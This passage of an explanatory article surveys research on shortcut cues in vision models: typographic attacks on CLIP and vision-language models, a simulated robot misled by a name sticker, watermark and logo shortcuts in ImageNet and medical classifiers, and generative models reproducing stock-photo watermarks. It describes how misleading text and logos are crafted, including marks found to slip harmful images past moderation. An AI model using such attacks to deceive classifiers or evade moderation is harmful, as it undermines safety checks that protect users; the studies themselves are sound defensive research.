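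Warning the model about the attack also had mixed results. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to SCAM's question made almost no difference, but in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), a similar instruction improved LLaVA 1.5's answers. The wording and the test both differed, so neither result necessarily applies to other models.

### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have since been superseded, and SCAM's results only cover models up to 2025. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran the most relevant test of newer models, using a harder visual question, in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*. They asked models whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated, and printed a short misleading label at the top of each picture. They counted how many originally correct answers changed, and used two random words as a control.

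On the first of two datasets, labeling real photos as fake changed 61.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 32.9% of GPT-5.4's, while random words changed 8.9% and 6.7%, respectively. Labeling AI-generated pictures as real changed 37.2% of Claude's correct answers and 45.2% of GPT-5.4's. The labels had less effect on real photos in the second dataset, where they changed 29.6% of Claude's correct answers and 18.6% of GPT-5.4's.

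These rates are far above those in SCAM, but the task is also harder. A clock is easy to recognize, while the signs that a picture is AI-generated are subtle. Without any label, the two models spotted fewer than half of the AI-generated pictures in the first dataset. When the visual evidence is this weak, even a little trust in the label can change the answer.

Larger models were not more resistant to the "fake" label in this test. With 100 real photos, the label changed 57% of the correct answers from the open model Qwen3.5 at 4 billion parameters, 90% at 9 billion and 89% at 27 billion. Across several models and kinds of misleading marks, attacks succeeded more often when models reasoned before answering in 42 of 48 comparisons. Some of the written reasoning included the label as evidence for the verdict.

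Poor reading cannot explain much in models like these. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models pictures in which each letter of a sharply outlined text was drawn over a softly shaded letter from another text. Claude Sonnet 5 transcribed 98.7% of the outlined texts perfectly, compared with 99.7% for people. But no model read more than 1% of the shaded texts at full resolution, even with detailed guidance, while people read 96.3%. The results show that people and models can read different words in the same picture, although the study tested transcription rather than an attack.

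### Attacks whose wording a model chooses

Early attacks on CLIP often used a randomly chosen category name. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) prompted models to suggest more confusing labels. In the simpler version, a model names the category most similar to the true one, such as another make of car. In the second, the model also writes a sentence to make the false label believable. In one example, the sentence attributes a car's old-fashioned look to the maker's revival of an old design.

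The researchers used up to 1,000 test pictures from each of five datasets, which covered pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. They printed the text on white strips above and below the picture, so that it hid nothing, and each model had to choose the right category from a short list that included the false ones. These are the accuracies, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | No text | Random category | Similar category, chosen by LLaVA | Category and description, written by GPT-4V |
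|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 22.2% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The term "self-generated" is only partly accurate, since each attack came from one model and the team used it against all four. The open models could not write useful descriptions. GPT-4V largely withstood random labels but lost 41 points to its own descriptions. Using a description from a different image added almost nothing to the attack on GPT-4V, which suggests that the description had to match the image. Even a mismatched description misled the weaker models more than the category name alone did.

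MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its poor reading. That may be true, but the model was already wrong about most of the pictures before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### Attacks spread over several images

A platform that screens uploads cannot reject every picture with words in it, because about half of web images contain some, but it might notice the same odd word on hundreds of pictures. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) therefore studies attacks on a set of images in which no word repeats.

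One study used 579 ImageNet photos from different categories, all of which a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B had classified correctly. It paired each photo with a different one-word category name as the attack text, and repeated the test with five different sets of photos. The best method gave each photo the unused word whose text representation was most similar to the photo, excluding its true category. This raised the success rate by 21% over random matching. Saving the most effective words for the photos that were hardest to attack worked no better than chance.

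Some of the resulting pairs make sense to a person, such as a dragonfly with the name of a butterfly family, or a baseball with the word "ballplayer". Others don't, such as a pizza with the word "sidewinder", a kind of snake, which was apparently close to pizza in the model's representations. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the clock and the taxi, since a word can change the model's answer with a smaller increase in similarity if its label is already very similar to the picture.

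The same pairs also worked on InstructBLIP, a model the team did not use to choose the words. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39%, while random words lowered it from 62% to 49%. But InstructBLIP chose between only two answers, so 63% without an attack is not much better than guessing.

### A household robot

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this in a simulated home where a robot has to find a named object and carry it to a given place. The simulation's standard robot uses an object detector that does not respond to written words. The researchers kept the detector to locate objects but added CLIP to choose the target.

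For each object the detector found, CLIP compared the cropped image with the name of the target. Without an attack, the target scored 0.28 to 0.30 for similarity and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.28. They then placed a sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object. A clearly visible sticker could also pass the threshold. The robot then recorded the sticker's position on its map as the target's location and did not check again before picking something up.

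The simulation has 1,199 tasks, but the robot could do few of them even without stickers. The researchers used only the 10 that it completed and the 49 in which it failed only at the final placement. The attack succeeded in 40 of these 59 tasks, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, the robot picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of the sticker. In 7 of the 40, it carried the wrong item to the destination and set it down. In the other 33, it failed at the placement, as it had before.

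The experiment shows how one misreading can persist through later actions. Its success rate is weak evidence about real household robots because the vulnerable component was an addition, the stickers were in favorable positions, and the simulation does not model the physics of gripping. The researchers recommend a second look just before the grasp, which might have prevented some of the failures, but they did not test it.

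### Is reading the label a mistake?

Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter to saying that CLIP "thinks" the labeled apple is an iPod. The model has to complete a caption such as "an image of ___" with a single category, so it can't answer with both an apple and a piece of paper with "iPod" on it, even though it may well represent both. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that better-worded candidate captions greatly reduced such errors, and Shah took this as evidence that CLIP does register the apple.

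Labels are also usually right. A box marked "tea" in an online shop nearly always contains tea, so the writing is good evidence for a model trained on such pictures. The Alignment Newsletter also describes an experiment by Stanislav Fort, who added the correct name to every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Lee and colleagues found the same effect with AI-generated images. They added the correct label to 100 pictures that a specialized detector had misjudged, which corrected 64% of the errors, compared with 38% for random words. For a second detector, the figures were 61% and 15%. So whether this tendency helps or harms depends on whether the label is true. SCAM uses only false labels, which makes it a fair test for an attack but a poor guide to how often written words mislead a model in ordinary use.

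Forced choices may overstate the failures too. Every SCAM question offers the attack word as one of only two answers, so a model that might have described "a clock next to a note" has to pick one. But the two-way choice doesn't fully explain the failures, because in Goh's tests the attack word had to beat all of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. SCAM's question to the large vision-language models also asks which entity the picture depicts, so a handwritten "taxi" doesn't make "taxi" the right answer. Some real systems also force a single label, as the robot's did when it decided what to pick up.

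Text in an image misleads a model mostly when the model can treat it as a possible answer to the question. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two open models on 600 attacked pictures, taken in equal parts from SCAM and two other collections. Adding the attack text lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Changing only the text's appearance, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while removing or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. In a second experiment, replacing the attack text with words unrelated to the question restored much of the lost accuracy, whether or not the words fitted the picture. Text in an image can also carry instructions, which some models follow instead of the user's request.

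A test that only rewards ignoring text could give a high score to a model that cannot read a street sign. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) therefore pairs two versions of the same scene, one where the model needs the text to answer and one where the text is a distraction. Neither recent large vision-language models nor existing defenses handled both versions well.

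## Watermarks, logos and camera traces as false evidence of a category

A watermark or source tag can mislead a classifier if it appeared mostly with one category in the training data. Unlike the words added in a typographic attack, which name a wrong answer, the mark doesn't have to name anything. The classifier only has to recognize it, so even a model that cannot read is vulnerable.

### The tag that meant "horse"

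*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos covering 20 categories. One used Fisher vectors, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network already trained on other images. Both scored well on the test photos, including those of horses.

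The team then made relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a decision. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where the photo had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, the same share as in the earlier invented example of Bayes' rule.

Two counterfactual tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photos made the classifier's "horse" decision much weaker but hardly changed the neural network's output. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

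The neural network also relied on a shortcut, which came from preprocessing rather than from a photographer or a website. The network accepts only square pictures, so the preprocessing software padded the borders of all the others. On aeroplane photos the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The team missed this artifact when they looked through the maps for all 20 categories, and found it only when software grouped similar maps together.

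### The watermark that meant "carton"

A similar shortcut affects ImageNet, which many more models have been trained on. Many of its training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the center that names a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton photos in the validation set (the images used for testing) has one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that a standard model, ResNet-50, recognized only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images. The shortcut did lower a test score in this case, but a low score for one of 1,000 categories doesn't show what caused it.

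To measure the effect, Li's team built ImageNet-W by overlaying a semi-transparent white watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, on every validation image. For each model, they report the change in accuracy over all images and the change on images of real cartons, where a model that relies on the watermark should improve.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all images (points) | Change, cartons only (points) |
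|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet labels | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet labels | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14, masked autoencoder | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

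MoCo v3 and the masked autoencoder learn from images without labels, but Li's team tested versions that had then received some training on ImageNet's labels. Across all the models in the benchmark, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average but rose by 26.7 points on cartons.

In ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" over all images rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so most of the new errors must have been predictions of wrong categories other than "carton".

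The result for CLIP is weaker than it may appear. The watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by only 0.01 to 0.03 points, so it hardly ever made CLIP mistake another object for a carton. ImageNet has 50 validation photos per category, so a gain of 12 percentage points on cartons is six photos. Still, Li and colleagues found watermarked carton photos in LAION too, so CLIP models could have learned the association from web captions.

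### Other scripts and other categories

Li's team also tried different watermarks on ResNet-50. These results are from an appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*:

| Watermark | Change, all images (points) | Change, cartons only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
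| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |

The researchers conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. This is true of the text's meaning, but its appearance clearly matters too. The Chinese numerals, with their simple shapes, did less than a quarter of the damage of the more complex characters. The Korean text, in a different script, did twice as much damage as the numerals. The Arabic and English watermarks lowered overall accuracy by 5 to 8 points but barely helped with cartons. Their effect may have little to do with the carton photos, since any text across the middle of a picture hides part of it.

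In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other affected categories. They put random strings of seven common characters on 998 ImageNet photos and ran the photos through 20 networks. For each of the 1,000 category outputs, they calculated how often a random watermarked photo produced a higher value than a random clean one. A result of 50% means the output does not react to the watermark, and 100% means every watermarked photo produced a higher value than every clean one.

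Chinese characters raised the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were highly sensitive to them. Some outputs consistently fell, so the absence of a watermark also counted as evidence. The measure only compares output values, and a sensitive output often changes without becoming the model's answer.

The same test with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits gave much weaker effects. The most sensitive categories, such as "web site" and "book jacket", do contain text. Text is reasonable evidence for these categories, so these results do not show a false association like the one with cartons.

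### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Many of the carton photos also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). A developer who erased only the central watermarks would leave this text in place.

Li and colleagues studied this problem with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of pictures. A ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

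The researchers then used a training method that gives extra weight to the groups of pictures where the model does worst. When they labeled which backgrounds were misleading, the loss from a misleading background fell to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object rose to 26.9. When they labeled the objects instead, the loss from a misleading object fell to 0.5 points, but the loss from a misleading background rose to 31.4.

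Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose that each cue agrees with the correct label with probability ρ in training, independently of the other cues. With unlimited data, a logistic regression gives each cue this weight:

w = log [ρ / (1 − ρ)]

The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the correct label and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. Its answer is correct if the total is above zero.

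Take an invented classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's own features agree with the label 92% of the time (weight 2.44), the background 95% (2.94) and a watermark 90% (2.20). The table shows the totals for pictures where the bird itself is clear:

| Picture | Both shortcuts in use | Watermark removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 1.70 | −0.50 | 4.64 |
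| Only the watermark misleads | 3.18 | 5.38 | 0.24 |
| Both mislead | −2.70 | −0.50 | 0.24 |

"Removed" means that the developer retrained the model on pictures where the cue was random, so that its weight became zero. Removing the watermark changes the first row from right to wrong. The weight of the background is still 2.94, so the model relies on it no more than before, but the bird alone does not outweigh it as the bird and watermark together did. Removing the background first would have been better here, because the bird alone outweighs the watermark.

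Either removal improved the worst case, shown in the last row. Alavi proves that in this simplified model, accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups can fall.

Alavi tested the prediction by pasting photos of birds onto land or water scenes and adding a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures and the watermark in 90%. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

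The evidence from ordinary ImageNet photos is thinner. Li's team retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures to make the model less dependent on texture. The gain from the watermark on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three photos, and the loss over all images went from 25.4 to 25.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that altering the textures leaves the watermark intact or makes it stand out more. This differs from Alavi's mechanism, in which the remaining shortcut does not become easier to see.

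### Models trained without category labels

A model trained without labels never learns that a picture is in the "carton" category. Whether this makes it less likely to use a watermark as evidence depends on the training method, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They count CLIP as unsupervised because it learns from captions rather than a fixed set of labels.

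Researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of several pretrained encoders to distinguish ImageNet's eight categories of truck. Relevance maps showed that CLIP's similarity score for two photos of garbage trucks was based partly on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. The researchers then added a logo to every test photo, so that its presence no longer helped identify the category. Accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. It changed by 0.3 percentage points or less with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two methods that use images alone, and fell by 0.6 points with a network trained on labels.

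This is consistent with CLIP's training objective, which rewards the model for using any text in a picture that helps match it with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two crops of the same picture. A logo in the corner is often missing from one of the crops, so it is probably a poor cue for these models.

The carton watermark is in the center, where it is more likely to survive cropping. That may be why MoCo v3, which also compares altered views of a picture, gained 44 points on cartons in Li's benchmark. The labels used in its last training step were also necessary, because they connected the watermark with the word "carton". The encoder only had to preserve the watermark for the classifier to use.

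An encoder can pass the problem on to models built with it. Kauffmann and colleagues built a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays using PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and their captions. Most of the negative scans came from one large hospital archive, while all the positive scans and a few negative ones came from a mixed collection on GitHub. The detector's overall accuracy was 88.6%, counting both classes equally. It made no mistakes on the hospital scans but wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negative scans from GitHub (40%). The maps showed that writing on the images led PubMedCLIP to rate positive scans as similar. With only 25 negative scans from GitHub, the true error rate could be quite different, but an error pattern like this is easy to miss in an overall score.

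Captions may help in other circumstances. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) found that self-supervised training on images and text made models less reliant on symbols added to chest X-rays. Each of five diagnoses had its own symbol. In training, 81% of the scans had the correct symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. In the test scans, each symbol appeared only on patients without the matching diagnosis. Logos differ from these invented symbols in an important way, because a logo's text can also appear in the caption.

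### Searching the web for marks that mislead

Researchers found the horse tag and the carton watermark by studying what particular models relied on. Qraitem and colleagues instead searched for misleading marks automatically, as the first step of their web artifact attacks.

They started with CC12M, the captioned web images described earlier, and used CLIP to find pictures that matched phrases such as "a photo of a graphic". Keeping the top 1% gave them about 87,000 candidates. In a random sample of 1,000 candidates, less than 2% were not graphics. They then used OCR to sort the candidates into plain text, graphics with text and graphics without text. They removed any text that exactly matched a category name, since that would be an ordinary typographic attack.

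Next, they scored each candidate for each target category. To find marks that suggest "senior", for example, they pasted a candidate at random positions on photos of younger people and counted how many the model now classified as seniors:

score = photos classified as the target / photos tested

Ten photos per category were enough for a stable estimate, but even a task with only two categories needs 870,000 test pictures for each target (10 × 87,000). Trying every candidate mark in every position would have multiplied this number, so the team tested positions only for the highest-scoring marks. The top center usually worked best.

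A pasted logo can also change the answer by hiding something important, such as a mouth in a test for smiling. To rule this out, the researchers covered the same area with a blank patch and kept only the photos that the model still classified correctly. The attack success rate over the N remaining photos is

success rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[answer with mark = target, and answer with blank patch = true category]

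where 1[…] is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model is tested on 100 photos and the blank patch alone changes the answer for 10 of them. If the mark produces the target category on 63 of the other 90, the success rate is 70%. The team calculated the final rates on photos that they had not used in the search.

They tested five tasks: recognizing gender, age, smiling, aircraft types and countries. Attacks using a single mark, about a tenth of the size of the image, succeeded up to 90% of the time. Plain text worked best, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Combining text with a graphic raised the rate to nearly 100% in some cases. Attacks on the three tasks about people worked better than those on aircraft and countries.

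Much of the text resembles a typographic attack with a spelling mistake. The effective marks included "senors" for seniors, "J^P^N" for Japan and "KID" for children. Their effect is not surprising, but a filter that looks for exact category names would miss them.

The graphics without text are better evidence that models associate symbols with categories. Models associated medical symbols with "senior", red-and-white designs with Japan, and brown logos with brown hair, although the last association could be based on color alone. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the associations to training data, but their experiments do not trace any of them to particular training images. The success rates are for the most effective of 87,000 marks, and an ordinary logo would presumably have much less effect.

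Many of the marks also worked on models that the team had not used to find them, with success rates of up to 90%. Their success rates dropped the most on SigLIP. An attacker could therefore find marks with a public model and use them against a private one.

A model trained on DataComp's better-filtered data was only slightly more resistant to misleading logos than one trained on LAION's. DataComp's filters favor images that match their captions and resemble those in standard benchmarks, and a picture with a logo can easily pass both tests.

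Describing the mark in the prompt helped somewhat more. For CLIP, the researchers used other software to describe the mark and added the description to each candidate caption, for example "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". For LLaVA, they asked the model to describe any text or graphics in the picture. This reduced attack success rates by up to 15% and helped least against graphics without text.

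An earlier toolkit, *SLANT* (2024), searched for logos that mislead models. In its best-known example, adding the Adidas logo to a photo of a person made a model classify the person as greedy. A photo can't show whether someone is greedy, so the model had no good evidence either way, and even a weak association with the logo could decide the answer. Some logos also made models classify harmful content as harmless, which is a more practical concern because someone could add one to a picture to get it past an automatic moderation system.

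### Camera and compression traces

A model trained on pixels isn't given the EXIF data that names the camera, but cameras and image software also leave faint traces in the pixels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 vision encoders detect these traces.

The researchers started with image processing, which they could control. They saved ImageNet photos with one of six JPEG compression settings, many of them impossible to tell apart by eye, and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from an encoder's output. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. With encoders trained on captions, such as CLIP, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time. It did equally well with these encoders at identifying three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. Encoders trained on images alone generally retained the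 least of this information, and those trained on labels varied widely.

Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers collected 356,459 photos with EXIF data from Flickr and covered the middle 95% of each one, which left too little to recognize the subject. They also kept each photographer's work out of the test set if any of it was in the training set. A classifier then had to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, and random guessing would be right 11% of the time. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier was right more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. This is far from reliable, but the classifier had only a thin border of each photo to use.

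Whether these traces alter a prediction depends on how the training photos were processed. Ramos and colleagues classified each test photo by finding the most similar training photos and taking a vote. When training photos from the wrong categories had the same compression as the test photo and those from the right category had a different one, accuracy fell substantially for the most sensitive encoders. Results also changed when the photos from the right category had the matching compression instead. When compression settings were assigned at random, accuracy stayed close to normal. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

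These setups were extreme, with a separate training set for every test photo. As with the horse tag, a trace is harmful only when it is correlated with the categories. That could easily happen in practice, for instance if all the photos of one product came from a single shop's website.

In a second test, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to find the matching photo from the other camera among photos of other things. Every encoder did worse when those other photos came from the same type of camera as the query. One fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

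Kauffmann and colleagues found that a change in image processing can also disrupt a factory inspection system. They studied a simple detector that looks for defects by comparing each photo, pixel by pixel, with photos of flawless products. It relied partly on fine pixel noise that came from a crude method of shrinking the photos and raised the detector's scores. When the researchers switched to a better method that smooths this noise away, picture quality improved, but the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

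It is only partly clear why CLIP-type encoders retain so many of these traces. Methods that learn from images alone usually distort the colors and blur the pictures during training, which teaches the encoder to ignore such differences. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP model with and without these distortions. The distortions greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on classification, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera traces. The lack of distortions cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP also trains without heavy distortions but retains less information about compression than other caption-trained encoders. Captions may also contribute. Radford's team found that some Flickr photo captions consist of camera settings, and a model can match these only by picking up traces of the camera.

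The traces can also be useful. Several detectors of AI-generated images are built on unmodified CLIP encoders, and Ramos and colleagues suspect that these detectors work because the encoders are sensitive to such traces.

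## Models that reproduce stock-photo watermarks and subtitle credits

A generative model trained on watermarked photos can draw the watermark into new pictures, and a speech recognizer trained on subtitles can add a subtitler's credit to the transcript of a recording with no speech. These models learn to match the distribution of their training data, and the training objective does not distinguish a logo in the corner from the rest of the picture.

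### Why frequent marks come back

Suppose 2% of all pictures in a dataset have an agency's watermark, but 40% of the pictures captioned "vector art" do. A model that matched this data perfectly would put the watermark on 40% of its pictures for the prompt "vector art", even though the prompt doesn't mention the agency, and on far fewer for most other prompts.

A mark can also appear because the input contains little information about the right output. For a speech recognizer, Bayes' rule gives

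P(text | audio) = P(text) × P(audio | text) / P(audio)

When someone speaks clearly, P(audio | text) is tiny for all but a few texts, so only those are serious candidates. A steady hiss is about equally likely whatever the text, so the result depends on P(text), which is how common each text was in training. Whisper learns P(text | audio) directly instead of calculating these terms separately, so its output for hiss depends more precisely on which text accompanied similarly uninformative audio in training. Zolkepli describes this as the language model in Whisper's decoder determining the output when the evidence in the audio is weak.

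The way a program picks words can make a phrase far more common in its output than in the training data. Suppose that hiss makes "thank" the most likely first word, at 12%, with the other 88% spread thinly over thousands of alternatives. A program that samples from these probabilities would start with "thank" 12% of the time. Tests of Whisper often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so every transcript of that hiss would start with "thank". Image generators like Stable Diffusion start each picture from new random noise, so a watermark may appear in one picture and not in the next, even with the same prompt.

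### Learned patterns and memorized copies

A watermark in a generated picture does not show that the model has copied a photo. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a British lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, the technical experts for both sides agreed that a model trained many times on one watermarked photo memorizes the whole photo, including the watermark. To learn the watermark separately, the model probably has to be trained on many different pictures that carry the same mark but have different captions.

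The experts could not say how many watermarked pictures a model must train on before it reproduces the watermark. The closest figure they had was from an earlier study of diffusion models, which found memorized images among those that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data. They also thought a memorized photo may be easier to reproduce than a watermark, because the photo's own caption is a good prompt for it, while no single caption goes with the watermark.

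In text, it is harder to tell whether a model has memorized a single training example or learned a pattern shared by many. When Whisper outputs "subtitles by the Amara.org community", it reproduces a string word for word, but that string appears in many files and doesn't belong to any one recording.

### Church photos and stock video

In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) worked with an image generator trained on photos of churches. About 11.4% of its pictures had stock-photo watermarks, which they wanted to prevent without retraining the model.

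They had a person label generated pictures as watermarked or clean until they had 30 watermarked ones, which took about three minutes. At a rate of 11.4%, this would mean looking at roughly 260 pictures. They then trained five small classifiers, each on the same 30 watermarked pictures and its own random selection of 30 clean ones. Multiplying the five scores gives an estimate r(x) of the probability that picture x is clean, which is high only if all five classifiers agree. While the generator removes noise from a picture step by step, the method predicts the finished picture, scores it and adjusts the next step to raise the score. The aim is to sample from a new distribution:

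p_new(x) ∝ p(x) × r(x)

A single classifier reduced the share of watermarked pictures to 3.02%. Using all five reduced it to 1.36%, and also repeating some of the steps reduced it to 0.76%. People checked 500 pictures in each of five trials. The last result is equivalent to discarding about 94% of the watermarked pictures and keeping all the clean ones. The generator is unchanged, so it would produce watermarks again without the classifiers. Yoon and colleagues judged by eye whether the remaining pictures were still as varied.

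The problem was more extreme in video models. Many early ones were trained on WebVid-10M, a collection of about 10 million captioned stock clips, nearly all with a Shutterstock watermark. ModelScope, a text-to-video model Alibaba released in 2023, became known for generating clips with a recognizable Shutterstock logo. When almost every training clip has the watermark, few captions are paired with clean video, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to help much.

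AnimateDiff, another video model from 2023, avoids this by building on an image generator that already made clean pictures. A small add-on module is first trained on individual WebVid frames so that it absorbs their look, including the watermark. A second module then learns motion, and the first is removed before the model generates videos. This works only because the model has another source of clean pictures.

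### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London, claiming among other things that the model put Getty's trade marks on pictures. The court therefore had to establish when this happened, and its November 2025 judgment contains unusually detailed evidence about watermarks in a commercial model.

The watermarks depended heavily on the prompt. In Getty's tests of versions 1.2 to 1.4, prompts with the words "news photo" produced Getty's watermark, and a prompt with "vector art" produced the watermark of iStock, a Getty company that sells many illustrations. In October 2022, a user told Getty that one prompt produced an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures. Shortly before the first release, a Stability employee had estimated that one in every 20 to 25 architectural renderings had a watermark.

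Getty had to show that each version had probably given at least one user in the UK a picture with each mark. The court reached these conclusions:

| Version | Released | Getty watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | August 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | From November 2022 | Yes | Not shown |
| XL | Mid-2023 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Not shown | Not shown |

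Better filtering of the training data probably explains most of the improvement. From version 1.2, the developers excluded pictures that a detector rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but this evidently left enough watermarked pictures for the model to learn the marks. In February 2023, an employee wrote that half of the data for a model then in training had watermarks. The next month, another wrote that an early version of XL was "making a watermark every other generation". These informal remarks may not concern the same model, but they are consistent with a model reproducing watermarks about as often as they appear in its training data. Stability then removed watermarked pictures before releasing XL. Staff also complained of random furniture in the generated pictures, which one linked to a "watermark killer", apparently a filter or an added function.

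Getty's lawyers chose prompts likely to produce a watermark, many of them captions from Getty's own website, so none of the experiments measured how often ordinary users saw one. Even so, 2,600 attempts with XL and version 1.6 produced no watermarks. A separate set of Getty experiments produced one with XL and three with version 1.6, but the court considered those prompts unrepresentative. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, and it was the unremarkable phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert".

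Stability ran 1,000 prompts from a public collection through four versions of the model, making 4,000 pictures with each, and found no watermarks. If the pictures were independent, zero in 4,000 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%. By Getty's count, users of Stability's own website had made 170 million pictures by October 2022, and 0.075% of those would be about 127,000. The experts agreed that Stability's test probably underestimated the rate and that Getty's overestimated it.

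The judge found infringement in only some of these cases. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes it as "limited" and "historic" infringement under the two sections of the Trade Marks Act that cover identical and confusingly similar marks. The judge rejected a claim under a third section, which protects the reputation of well-known marks, and did not decide a related claim of passing off.

Getty's copyright claim failed. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that any of it took place in the UK, but it still argued that the trained model was an "infringing copy" of its photos. The court disagreed because the model's weights had never contained or stored the photos (Smith and Hodea, 2025, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*). Whether the model stored the photos mattered little for the trade mark claims, since a recognizable logo on a picture can infringe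 however the model learned it.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

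### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

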